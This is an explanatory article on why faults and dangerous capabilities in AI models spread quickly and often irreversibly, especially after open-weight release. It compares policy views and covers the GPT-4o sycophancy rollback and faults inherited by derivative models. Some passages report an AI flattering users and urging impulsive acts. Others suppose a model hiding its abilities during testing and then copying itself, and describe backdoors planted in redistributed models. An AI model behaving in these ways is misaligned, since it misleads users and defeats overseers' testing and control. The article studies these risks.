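# The rapid and irreversible worldwide spread of faults and dangerous capabilities in general-purpose AI

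## What the 2024 report said and how AI models spread

General-purpose AI is AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as holding a conversation, writing computer code or producing images. These models cost a great deal to train but very little to copy or to offer to one more user. A new model can therefore reach people in much of the world within weeks or months, along with any defect or dangerous ability it has.

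*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) argues that this makes many AI risks worse at once. Work on the report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired it, and 75 experts contributed, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. This interim report came out in May 2024 and was presented at the AI Seoul Summit the same month. It synthesises existing research, so it supports the claim with an argument and citations, not new experiments.

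The 2024 report distinguishes risks from risk factors. A risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A risk factor is a condition that makes several risks more likely or more severe without being a harm itself. For example, if a chatbot gives wrong drug doses, the wrong dose is the harm, and the chatbot's use in a hundred countries is a risk factor. Such wide use is harmless in itself and usually a benefit, but it multiplies the wrong doses, and it would multiply biased hiring advice or help with cyberattacks in the same way.

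Section 4.4.1 lists rapid spread as one of seven technical risk factors. The other six are that developers cannot test a system in every situation where people will use it, that they understand little of how it works inside, that it may act on goals they did not intend, that evaluation methods are immature, that harmful behaviour gets past debugging, and that some developers are building systems that act with less human oversight. Rapid spread does damage only if something is wrong with the model, and several of the other factors make it likely that a developer will release such a model without knowing.

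### The paragraph step by step

After comparing AI systems to other software, the 2024 report concludes that a new fault or harmful capability can quickly have "a global and sometimes irreversible impact". A fault here is an unintended defect that users would want repaired, such as a bias, a security vulnerability or a harmful tendency. A dangerous capability is an ability that some users want and can use to do serious harm, such as writing working cyberattacks.

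The 2024 report starts from the fact that a small number of models, some proprietary and some free to download, reach many millions of users. A fault in one of them reaches everyone who relies on it, which is why the report links this point to its discussion of single points of failure. Its example of speed is ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which passed 100 million users within two months and set a growth record for consumer applications. An update can spread faster than a new product because the users have already signed up. When the provider replaces one version with the next, a large user base gets the new version's vulnerabilities.

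The writers argue that the spread becomes irreversible once a developer releases a model openly. Nobody then has a practical way to remove it from the market, even if it has a fault or a capability that helps malicious users.

But publishing a model also lets many more people, with more varied backgrounds, look for its faults. The developer or somebody else can fix the faults they find and encourage users to update. Outsiders can also customise the model, and a customised version may not share the original's flaws. None of this stops deliberate misuse, because a person who wants help with a cyberattack has no reason to install a version that won't provide it. The writers think the danger a release adds depends on its marginal risk, meaning the risk beyond what existing models and other technologies such as internet search already pose.

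The 2024 report states that it is not assessing the overall impact of open-source models, so it would be unfair to cite the paragraph as a verdict against publishing them.

The summary box at the head of section 4.4.1 makes a smaller claim than the body. Its one sentence on the subject says, in effect, that developers can deploy a system very quickly to very many users, so a faulty one could do rapid and global harm. The box does not mention dangerous capabilities or use the word "irreversible". These omissions matter because a company might fix the problem described in the box with its next update, but may have no means of fixing the one described in the body.

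### Hosted and open-weight models

Hosted and open-weight models differ in who holds the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Whoever has the weights can run the model and change it. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and people use it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

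The interim report mostly used "open source" for models whose weights can be downloaded. The full report that followed, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), uses more exact terms. Open source requires a licence that lets anyone use, study, modify and share the model, and people still disagree about whether the developer must also publish the training code and data. Many open-weight models don't meet the requirements for open source. This difference doesn't affect whether a model can be recalled, since the weights alone are enough to run a copy.

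| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can copy it? | The provider, barring theft or a leak | Anyone who downloads it, and anyone they pass the file to |
| Who can change it? | The provider, and customers where the provider offers fine-tuning | Anyone with a copy and enough computing power |
| Who can monitor its use? | The provider | Whoever runs each copy; the developer cannot see private use |
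| Who can update it? | The provider, for all users at once | The developer can publish a new version, and each user decides whether to adopt it |
| Who can withdraw it? | The provider, by ending access | Nobody completely; the developer can end official supply, but downloaded copies remain |

Fine-tuning, in the second row, is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. A derivative model is one made by modifying another model's weights. A popular open-weight model can have a great many derivatives, each maintained separately or not at all.

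Copying a model needs no special equipment. Bengio's 2025 report gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion weights and fits on a USB stick. At two bytes per weight, the weights take up about 810 gigabytes. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which puts off casual users, but a motivated person can get a copy elsewhere. Licences that forbid harmful uses are a legal deterrent but don't physically prevent those uses.

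In daily practice, the two routes differ most in monitoring. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, notes that producers of open-weight models cannot monitor use or step in when someone misuses a model. As partial substitutes, developers can put identifying patterns into the weights, and researchers can try to infer whether one model descends from another. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes making such methods work after someone modifies the model as an open problem.

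The hosted column makes providers look slightly better than they are, because it lists what they are able to do. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI compares release types and rates proprietary developers' ability to mitigate misuse as the highest available "but currently insufficient", against "almost none" for open-weight developers. Hosted models can also leak or be stolen. The largest Llama 3.1 model reportedly leaked before Meta released it. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they warn that stolen weights would pose much the same risks as published ones, possibly with none of the mitigations.

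Both editions of the *International AI Safety Report* set out seven levels of access to a model, ranging from wholly private to fully open. A developer can offer an app, then an API, then fine-tuning through the API, and can still end each of these. It loses that option only when the weights become available for download. In a staged release, the developer gives access to progressively larger groups before publishing the weights, or instead of publishing them, and looks for problems while it can still withdraw access.

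### Speed, reach and irreversibility

The interim report's key sentence combines three properties that need not occur together. Speed is how quickly a model comes into wide use after its release. Reach is how many people and places it affects. Irreversibility means that no one can undo the spread.

ChatGPT's first two months are evidence of speed and reach, but not of irreversibility, because OpenAI could have changed the model or switched it off at any time. An obscure open-weight model may take a year to reach a few hundred users, yet it is beyond recall from the first download. The spread that the sentence describes is most worrying when it is fast, wide and irreversible, as it may be for a widely used open-weight model. Reach is also hardest to measure for such a model, since no one sees all the private copies and derivatives.

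Reach alone changes which faults a developer can afford to miss. Take a fault that harms one user in 100,000. In a product with 10,000 users it will probably harm nobody. In one with 100 million users it harms about a thousand people, and a testing team of ordinary size would very likely not have met it before release. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

In the 2024 wording, "irreversible" can mean either that nobody can recall a released model or that nobody can undo the harm a model causes. Hosted models can have irreversible effects, because a provider that corrects its chatbot's medical advice does not help someone who has already followed the old advice. An open-weight release is permanent but may never cause significant harm. The interim report's evidence concerns the recall of models, and the paragraph does not settle how often permanent release leads to permanent harm.

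Faults and dangerous capabilities also need to be distinguished because they give users opposite incentives. Most people who run a faulty model would like the repaired version, so the obstacle is getting it to them, whereas people who want a dangerous capability will avoid any version that lacks it. Some defects fit both categories. For example, a weakness that lets someone get around a model's safeguards (the training and filters meant to stop it from helping with harm) is a fault to the developer and most users, but it gives an attacker a reason to keep the old copy.

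### The claim after 2024

By January 2025 the one paragraph had grown into a whole section. Section 2.4 of Bengio's full report, which had 96 contributing experts, covers open-weight models. It explains that erasure fails because, by the time a developer wants the model back, various people have made their own copies, so no "wholesale rollback" is possible. The 2024 report had said that developers could fix a fault and encourage users to update. The 2025 report adds that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone, whereas nobody can guarantee that the people building on an open-weight model will adopt one, and that biases or vulnerabilities in the original pass into the products built on it. The section does not mention ChatGPT's growth and says little about speed. The writers still give no overall verdict on openness. They set out benefits and risks and expect different governments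 to reach different conclusions.

Bengio and colleagues are bluntest in section 3.4 of the February 2026 edition, which says that open-weight releases are irreversible. This claim is in one way stronger than the 2024 report's, because it drops the word "sometimes". But the 2024 claim was about a model's impact, while the new one is about the act of releasing a model, which never needed that qualifier.

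The 2026 edition also added a reason for urgency. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba in China had published models that came close to the best closed ones, and the estimated lead of closed models on prominent benchmarks had shrunk to less than a year. Models that nobody can recall are therefore not far behind the best that exist. The 2026 edition covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, so it leaves out bias, which the 2025 edition had named among the flaws that open release can perpetuate. Its examples of inherited flaws are vulnerability to attack and the ability to get around monitoring.

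The focus narrowed further after an international scientific meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026. In the research priorities that followed, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries wrote that the risks of open-weight models spread across borders and irreversibly once the weights are released, which makes managing misuse a shared international interest. This is close to the 2024 sentence but adds a political conclusion. The statement concerns misuse and leaves out the earlier point that outsiders can find and repair faults. The contributors put more weight on preparing society for misuse that nobody has managed to prevent.

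The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI makes most of the same points separately in its July 2026 report. Unlike the interim report, the panel does not present rapid, irreversible spread as one factor that aggravates many risks. It repeats the figure of 100 million ChatGPT users in two months as evidence that adoption is outpacing policymaking. In a separate box on open-source AI, it states that developers can neither restrict nor retract access after an open release. Elsewhere it notes that mistakes with AI are not always reversible.

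This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of reports suggests, because Bengio chaired all three editions of the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel and sat on the steering committee for the Singapore priorities, and several other writers worked on more than one of these documents. The central fact, that a model cannot be recalled once people have downloaded it, is obvious enough that it hardly needs independent confirmation. Its implications are more open to dispute. The UN panel also lists it as an advantage, because a country that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep sensitive data at home, and the producer cannot cut off the country's access.

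## Three views on what follows from irreversible release

Almost everyone in the debate about open-weight models accepts that nobody can recall a model once it has been released. Even Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restricting such models, concedes that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control". The companies that signed it disagree with their critics about how developers and governments should respond.

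On the precautionary view, a step nobody can undo needs a stricter test beforehand. On the marginal-risk view, openness makes AI safer in so many ways that only the risk a release adds should count against it. People who hold the adaptation view expect dangerous capabilities to spread whatever developers do, and want society to prepare. Many writers combine these views, so they often differ mainly over who must prove what before a release.

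### The precautionary view

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made the precautionary case early, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accepted that open-source software, and open AI models up to then, had done much more good than harm. But they worried that models in the near future might help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, and they thought some would be too risky to publish, "at least initially".

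The argument is that a developer's last chance to prevent harm from an open-weight model comes before release, so pre-release tests have to catch problems that a hosted provider could find and fix later. The tests also have to cover modified versions of the model, because anyone with the weights can remove its safeguards or fine-tune it to add new abilities. Good behaviour in the developer's tests therefore doesn't show that the model will stay safe after release.

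A developer can also publish a hosted model later, but cannot withdraw one that is already published (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). Waiting can be better even when release has a positive expected value. As an invented example, suppose a model has a 95% chance of being safe, in which case publishing it brings a benefit of 10, and a 5% chance of being dangerous, in which case publishing it does harm of 100. The expected value of publishing at once is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.

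Now suppose the developer first gives vetted testers six months with the model. The delay reduces the benefit from 10 to 9, but the testers will discover any danger. The expected value rises to 0.95 × 9 = 8.55. Even if the testers would miss the danger half the time, the expected value is 6.05. But if a competitor publishes an equally dangerous model in the meantime, the harm happens anyway and the delay achieves little.

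Publishing source code has generally helped defenders more than attackers, since many people look for bugs and can fix them. That seems to count against all this, but Seger and colleagues expect highly capable models to favour attackers more. Someone with the weights can switch off safeguards and find weaknesses that would be hard to discover from outside. Defenders need a lot of time and money to find and repair those weaknesses, and the developer cannot make anyone install the repair. Seger and colleagues would rather pursue the benefits of openness through staged release, access for researchers and auditors, and wider public involvement in decisions about AI.

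#### Lower thresholds for open weights

In 2026, Tse and colleagues turned the precautionary view into a procedure. They work for Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models. Their framework applies only to open-weight models that come close to the best available in areas where they could do serious harm.

On one view, a release should be judged by the environment in which people will run the model, who might cause harm with it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand and recover from that harm. A release crosses the threshold when the first three factors together create more risk than society can absorb.

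Open weights raise the risk because nobody can filter requests or ban abusers centrally, as a hosted provider can. Publication also gives the model to everyone at once, from casual users to teams with as much money and skill as the developer. A professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result, which people without any technical skill can then download.

Evaluators also have to measure how capable a well-resourced team could make the model by fine-tuning it. For example, if 70 were unacceptable on a hypothetical scale of cyberattack skill, a model that scored 55 as released but 70 after fine-tuning would already be unacceptable. Tse and colleagues therefore treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower as-released capability than a hosted one.

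They then sort models into three zones. Developers can publish the weights of a green-zone model, but should restrict or stage access to a yellow-zone model, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. They should suspend the release of a red-zone model. If a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, hosting platforms and other organisations have to limit the damage.

#### Why the framework leaves out loss of control

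Tse and colleagues' list of risks that openness makes worse excludes systemic risks to society and loss of control, in which people can no longer constrain an AI system. They say there is no substantial evidence that open release increases these risks compared with hosted release, and promise to add them if evidence appears. A companion framework for frontier models in general sets a red line for loss of control, and Tse and colleagues would still suspend the release of a model that crossed it, but they don't add an extra safety margin for openness.

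Their reason still fits poorly with precaution. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety. A lack of evidence about loss of control calls for similar caution.

Openness might also reduce this risk. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that open weights help outside researchers study how to keep AI under control and make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt estimated that open-weight models able to help amateurs make bioweapons would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year. Most of that estimate comes from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people. An added chance of a third of a percent a year would give 100,000 expected deaths. Greenblatt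 still thought the benefits for controlling later, more powerful AI probably outweighed the deaths, but did not campaign for such releases.

Greenblatt expected open release to become harmful on balance once models could make algorithmic progress about 1.5 times as fast, or could copy themselves and keep running without human help. One reader objected that they had seen little sign that safety researchers, who mostly worked with small models, used DeepSeek's largest open-weight ones. Another feared that a model might hide its abilities during testing, then start copying itself once the developer had published it. If either is right, Tse and colleagues may be too quick to treat open and hosted release as equal on this risk.

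The main practical objection to the precautionary view is that strict tests constrain only the developers who adopt them. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which sells access to hosted models, therefore wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He acknowledges that this requirement would need to be global and include China, and thinks limited cooperation may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing AI-made biological weapons. Without such an agreement, careful developers can still delay the spread of any capability that only they have, but they can do little about one that a less careful competitor is ready to publish.

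### The marginal-risk view

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) begins with the social benefits of openness. Outsiders can look for faults in an open model. They can also adapt it, so one company no longer decides alone how the model should behave.

If developers customise open-weight models in many different ways, fewer of them may fail at once, which could limit the damage from a single fault. Kapoor and colleagues compare widely used models to computer processors. The Meltdown and Spectre attacks were so serious because a huge number of machines relied on processors from Intel or based on ARM designs. Customising a model does not remove every flaw in the original, however, so chatbots built on the same model can look different and still share a weakness.

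For the dangers, Kapoor and colleagues propose a six-step test of marginal risk. They applied it to two kinds of misuse in February 2024:

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who might do what? | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups alter pictures of people they know or of public figures |
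| 2. How large is the risk without open models? | Attackers already have automated tools | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping software |
| 3. What defences exist? | Layers of security, and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software is already widespread |
| 4. What do open models add? | No known successful malicious use at the time | Non-experts can make images of a specific person; several real cases |
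| 5. Can new defences cope? | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | With difficulty, as the models run on a phone or laptop |
| 6. What is uncertain? | Whether defenders will keep their better access and invest in using it | Whether laws and platforms can reach private and anonymous channels |
| Added risk | Low | Considerable |

The image case shows that a marginal-risk test doesn't always favour openness. It is also an example of irreversible harm, because people will go on misusing the models already in circulation even if later ones have strong safeguards.

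Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had not completed all the steps. Those six had therefore not shown an added risk, though this does not mean the risk is low. The test also leaves out dangers nobody has thought of yet, and it does not weigh the risk of a release against its benefits.

The US government took a similar position in 2024. In *Public Safety*, part of a report on open weights, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) accepted that a release "cannot feasibly be reversed". But it considered the added biological and cyber risks unclear and valued outsiders' potential help in finding vulnerabilities. According to EA Crux Project's *Open Source Safety*, the agency recommended that the government monitor the risks without imposing immediate restrictions.

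These judgements concern the models of early 2024. The agency wrote then that no model, open or closed, gave more help with biological and similar weapons than the internet did. By mid-2025, as Greenblatt notes, Anthropic could no longer rule out that its hosted model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. A low estimate of added risk from one generation of models is therefore weak evidence that the next will also add little risk.

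#### The 2026 open letter

The argument became more heated in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the release prompted the open letter. The letter began with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. By 2 August it had 235, including OpenAI, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

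The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This is the weak point of their case when a release is irreversible, because nobody can withdraw the model after someone demonstrates the harm.

In his reply, Amodei agrees with much of the letter and opposes a ban on open weights, but doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence takes years even in the best case. Both sides have money at stake, so it makes sense to judge the arguments separately from the people who make them. Nvidia sells chips to everyone who runs models, and critics accuse Anthropic of trying to protect its closed-model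 business.

#### How small risks add up

The marginal-risk test has wide support. Bengio reported in January 2025 that a high-level consensus had formed around judging openness by the risk it adds, and Tse and colleagues also use the idea. Choosing what to compare a release with is harder. If two companies plan to publish equally dangerous models in the same month, each can truthfully say that its release adds almost nothing, although together they add a great deal.

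A series of releases creates a similar problem, since each one becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten releases in a row each raise the risk of a serious cyberattack by only 5%. Together they raise it by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of the same problem, and Tse and colleagues want developers to review the total increase regularly.

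Supporters of the marginal-risk view can reply that defences improve as well, which is why the test has a fifth step. If each release raises the risk by 5% and defenders then cut it by 5%, the risk after ten releases is slightly lower than at the start, since (1.05 × 0.95)¹⁰ ≈ 0.975. But a developer who examines one release at a time cannot tell whether defences are keeping up. Measuring each release against a baseline from a fixed date, as well as against the latest models, would show this.

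### The adaptation view

People who hold the adaptation view doubt that anyone can stop the spread for long. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that controlling which models exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as more developers build advanced AI, and that such controls block good uses along with bad ones. They propose to complement these controls with adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread.

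Nuclear weapons are the usual example of a dangerous technology that governments have kept from spreading freely. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* treats the comparison as a warning, because controlling those weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. That control was somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, whereas a published model is a file that anyone can copy. Training a leading model does require large numbers of advanced chips, which is why Amodei wants to keep them from China. Control is therefore much more practical before a release than after it.

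Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks society should make better use of the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability. She discusses these periods, called "adaptation buffers", in *Helen Toner*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she describes using them as more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to keep a capability out of bad hands permanently.

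If a leading company shows that its hosted model can find serious flaws in hospital software, and an open-weight model can do the same a year later, hospitals have a year to find and fix the flaws. So the adaptation view still gives developers a reason to delay a release, if somebody uses the delay. This is close to the position of Seger and colleagues, who expect some models to become safe to publish as society grows more resilient.

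The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* offers some support for the idea that a society can live with irreversible spread. It notes that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly and in large numbers without making the internet collapse. The report was discussing loss of control over AI agents, but the comparison also applies to open weights.

The comparison with computer viruses does not show that the harm will be small, since those viruses can do a lot of damage without bringing down the internet. Society also copes with them partly because defenders can distribute a software update quickly. Nobody can update the human immune system that way, so the comparison is more reassuring about cyberattacks than about engineered diseases.

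The biggest weakness of the adaptation view is that the preparations may not happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists many possible measures, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA, keeping offline backups and stockpiling vaccines, but finds little concrete evidence of how well most of them work against AI risks. It also notes that because everyone benefits from a more resilient society, no single company has much reason to pay for it. The UK AI Security Institute offered grants worth up to £4 million in total for protecting societal systems, while private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes that money is meant to support.

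Tse and colleagues write that whether a model is acceptable can depend on the resilience of the society that receives it. But an open-weight model reaches every society at once, a difficulty they do not resolve. A developer might decide that its own country is ready and publish a model that also reaches countries with weaker hospitals and no checks on DNA orders.

### Where the views divide

Much of the disagreement comes down to three questions about facts.

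Outside scrutiny is a strong argument for openness if most people who run a faulty model soon install the corrected version, because each fault outsiders find then makes the models in use safer. If most people keep the old version, publishing a fault can help attackers more than users, which strengthens the case for finding faults before release.

**Can developers keep dangerous capabilities out of the models they publish?** If they can, for example by removing certain material from the training data, they can take precautions without giving up much. A company could publish a model that is useful for medicine or programming but lacks the knowledge to help make a weapon. If other people can cheaply restore that knowledge, the developer has to choose between keeping the weights private and accepting the risk.

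**Do defences arrive in time?** A staged release may be enough if defenders can finish their work during the delay. A year may be long enough to repair important software but much too short to develop and distribute a vaccine. If defenders need several years and competitors are only months behind, a developer that waits will reduce the harm only a little.

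## Whether faults can be repaired after a model has spread

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though not all of them will have used the faulty version.

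OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable, and it ended the episode about five days after the rollout began.

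The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The tests missed the fault partly because none of the pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it, but people often enjoy flattery, so the fault made the model look better in this test. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the favourable results and released it, which it later called the wrong decision.

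*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this rollback with the release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company. People were downloading it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI had no way to reverse the release. If gpt-oss-120b had had a similar fault, which the paper does not claim, OpenAI could not have repeated the April repair. It could not even have applied the quick first fix, because whoever runs a copy of the model writes its system prompt.

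The same central control that let OpenAI remove the faulty update quickly had also let it give that update to everyone within two days, without announcing it in advance. People who run their own copy of an open-weight model are safer from a bad update, but they are worse off if the model was faulty from the start.

### How derivative models inherit faults

Fine-tuning changes some of a model's behaviour but may leave much of the rest unchanged. Suppose a model misunderstands a regional dialect, and a hospital fine-tunes it to summarise patient notes written in standard English. The hospital's version will probably still have this fault, and the hospital may not find out until a patient uses the dialect.

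Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared two of Meta's Llama models, one of which handles images and appears to build on a text-only relative of the other. On multiple-choice questions that both got wrong, the two models picked the same wrong answer 97% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the three wrong options. Meta made both models, so this doesn't show how much of this similarity remains when an outsider fine-tunes a model heavily.

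Links between models aren't always public. In the same data, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Whatever the explanation, a customer who learned of a fault in one would have had no obvious reason to check the other.

Fine-tuning can also introduce faults. Tse and colleagues note that ordinary, harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards by accident.

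A model can have a very large number of derivatives, each of which might need a separate repair. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026. Many of these may have hardly any users, so the count is a poor guide to how many people a fault in Qwen would reach.

When the original developer corrects a model, its derivatives do not change. The people who maintain a derivative have to hear about the correction, repeat their fine-tuning on the new weights, test the result and publish it. Then their users have to install it. If 60% of maintainers publish a repaired version and 60% of their users install it, only 36% of the derivatives' users get the repair (assuming each derivative has the same number of users). If users get the derivatives through other companies,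 and only 60% of those companies pass on the repair, the share falls to about 22%.

Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, sometimes in several countries. Anyone along the way can add a harmful behaviour, such as a backdoor activated by a secret phrase, and it may be hard to establish afterwards who was responsible.

### How long a flawed version stays in use

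Even without such chains, slow updating can keep a fault in circulation for a long time. Suppose a developer publishes a corrected model, nobody new adopts the flawed one, and each month 20% of its remaining users replace it. After *n* months, the share of the original users still running the flawed model is 0.8ⁿ, which is 6.9% after a year.

Suppose that 2% of users never update, perhaps because they have forgotten the model is there. The other 98% behave as before, so the share becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.8ⁿ, or 8.7% after a year.

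| Months after the correction | Everyone updates eventually | 2% never update |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.2% | 52.2% |
| 6 | 26.2% | 27.7% |
| 12 | 6.9% | 8.7% |
| 24 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 36 | 0.03% | 2.0% |

In the first six months, users who never update add little to the number exposed, and a developer would do better to persuade the other users to update sooner. After two years, those who never update make up about four-fifths of the users still exposed. Of 10 million initial users, roughly 246,000 would still be running the flawed version, compared with 47,000 if everyone updated eventually.

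These rates are invented. The real ones can't be worked out from download figures, which record when people take a copy but not when they stop using it. The real rate probably also varies with the fault. A company might take only days to replace a model that leaks customer data, but keep using one that is slightly worse at Portuguese.

Some users have good reasons to wait. A company may have spent months testing its product with one version of a model, and a corrected version can behave differently in ways unrelated to the correction. This caution seems reasonable after the GPT-4o episode.

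#### The House chairs' warning

A dispute about Chinese models gives a rough idea of how long replacement takes. On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The investigation began that April, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The investigators looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

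In a House Homeland Security Committee report (2026), the chairs warn that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. They say these derivatives are far harder to trace than physical equipment and that replacing them "can take months of work".

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) gives a much longer period, reporting a warning that removal would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In the chairs' foreword, however, those figures refer to Huawei and ZTE equipment that had become part of American telephone networks. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs fear that AI will follow the same course, but they estimate that replacing a model would take months.

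That is still much longer than OpenAI's 24 hours, but OpenAI was restoring a version it already had. A company that gives up a model has to choose another, adapt it and test it. The chairs also want the government to act early, which is easier to argue for if removing a model is difficult.

Their 12 recommendations include an AI bill of materials, which lists the models inside a product. The chairs worry mainly about Chinese influence, but the list would be just as useful when an American model has an accidental fault. A hospital that doesn't know which model its scheduling software contains can't know that it needs the corrected version.

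### Whether using different models limits the damage

If repairs are slow, avoiding reliance on a single model can also limit the damage. Bengio's 2024 report warned that if finance, cybersecurity and defence all adopted the same few models, one flaw could cause simultaneous failures across those sectors. In one scenario it described, attackers overload a widely used AI service and disrupt the public infrastructure that depends on it. In another, several banks that use the same model make similar choices and destabilise a market.

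Having several providers helps when one is overloaded or goes down, because customers can switch to another even if both models make the same mistakes. A second model helps against wrong answers only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's.

Different models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues examined 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the smaller group, compared with 33% expected by chance. In the larger group, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

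Some wrong options tempt people as well as models, which could explain some of this agreement. To try to account for this, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, gave 38 models questions from ten benchmarks and estimated how tempting each wrong answer was from the other models' mistakes. They also measured how similar two models were by compressing their answers to unrelated, open-ended prompts, because texts with shared patterns take up less space when compressed together. Excess agreement on wrong answers was 48% lower among the most different pairs than among the most similar ones, but still above chance.

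#### What a second opinion is worth

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, worked out how much independent evidence several models provide. They asked models to judge which of two answers was better, and used the formula

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and three judges count as three. If the errors always coincide, ρ is 1 and three judges count as one.

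For GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, ρ was 0.56. Together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They were right 92% of the time on average, but a customer who asked all three would have caught fewer of their mistakes than one would expect from models made by three different companies.

The errors of leading models and small open-weight models were much less correlated, at 0.07 on average. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and a majority vote of the mixed group was slightly less accurate than a vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% against 93.3%). A weak model can therefore be of little use as a safeguard even when its errors differ from those of leading models.

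Letting several models vote can even be less accurate than using the best one alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that answered incorrectly tended to choose the same option and could outvote the ones that were right.

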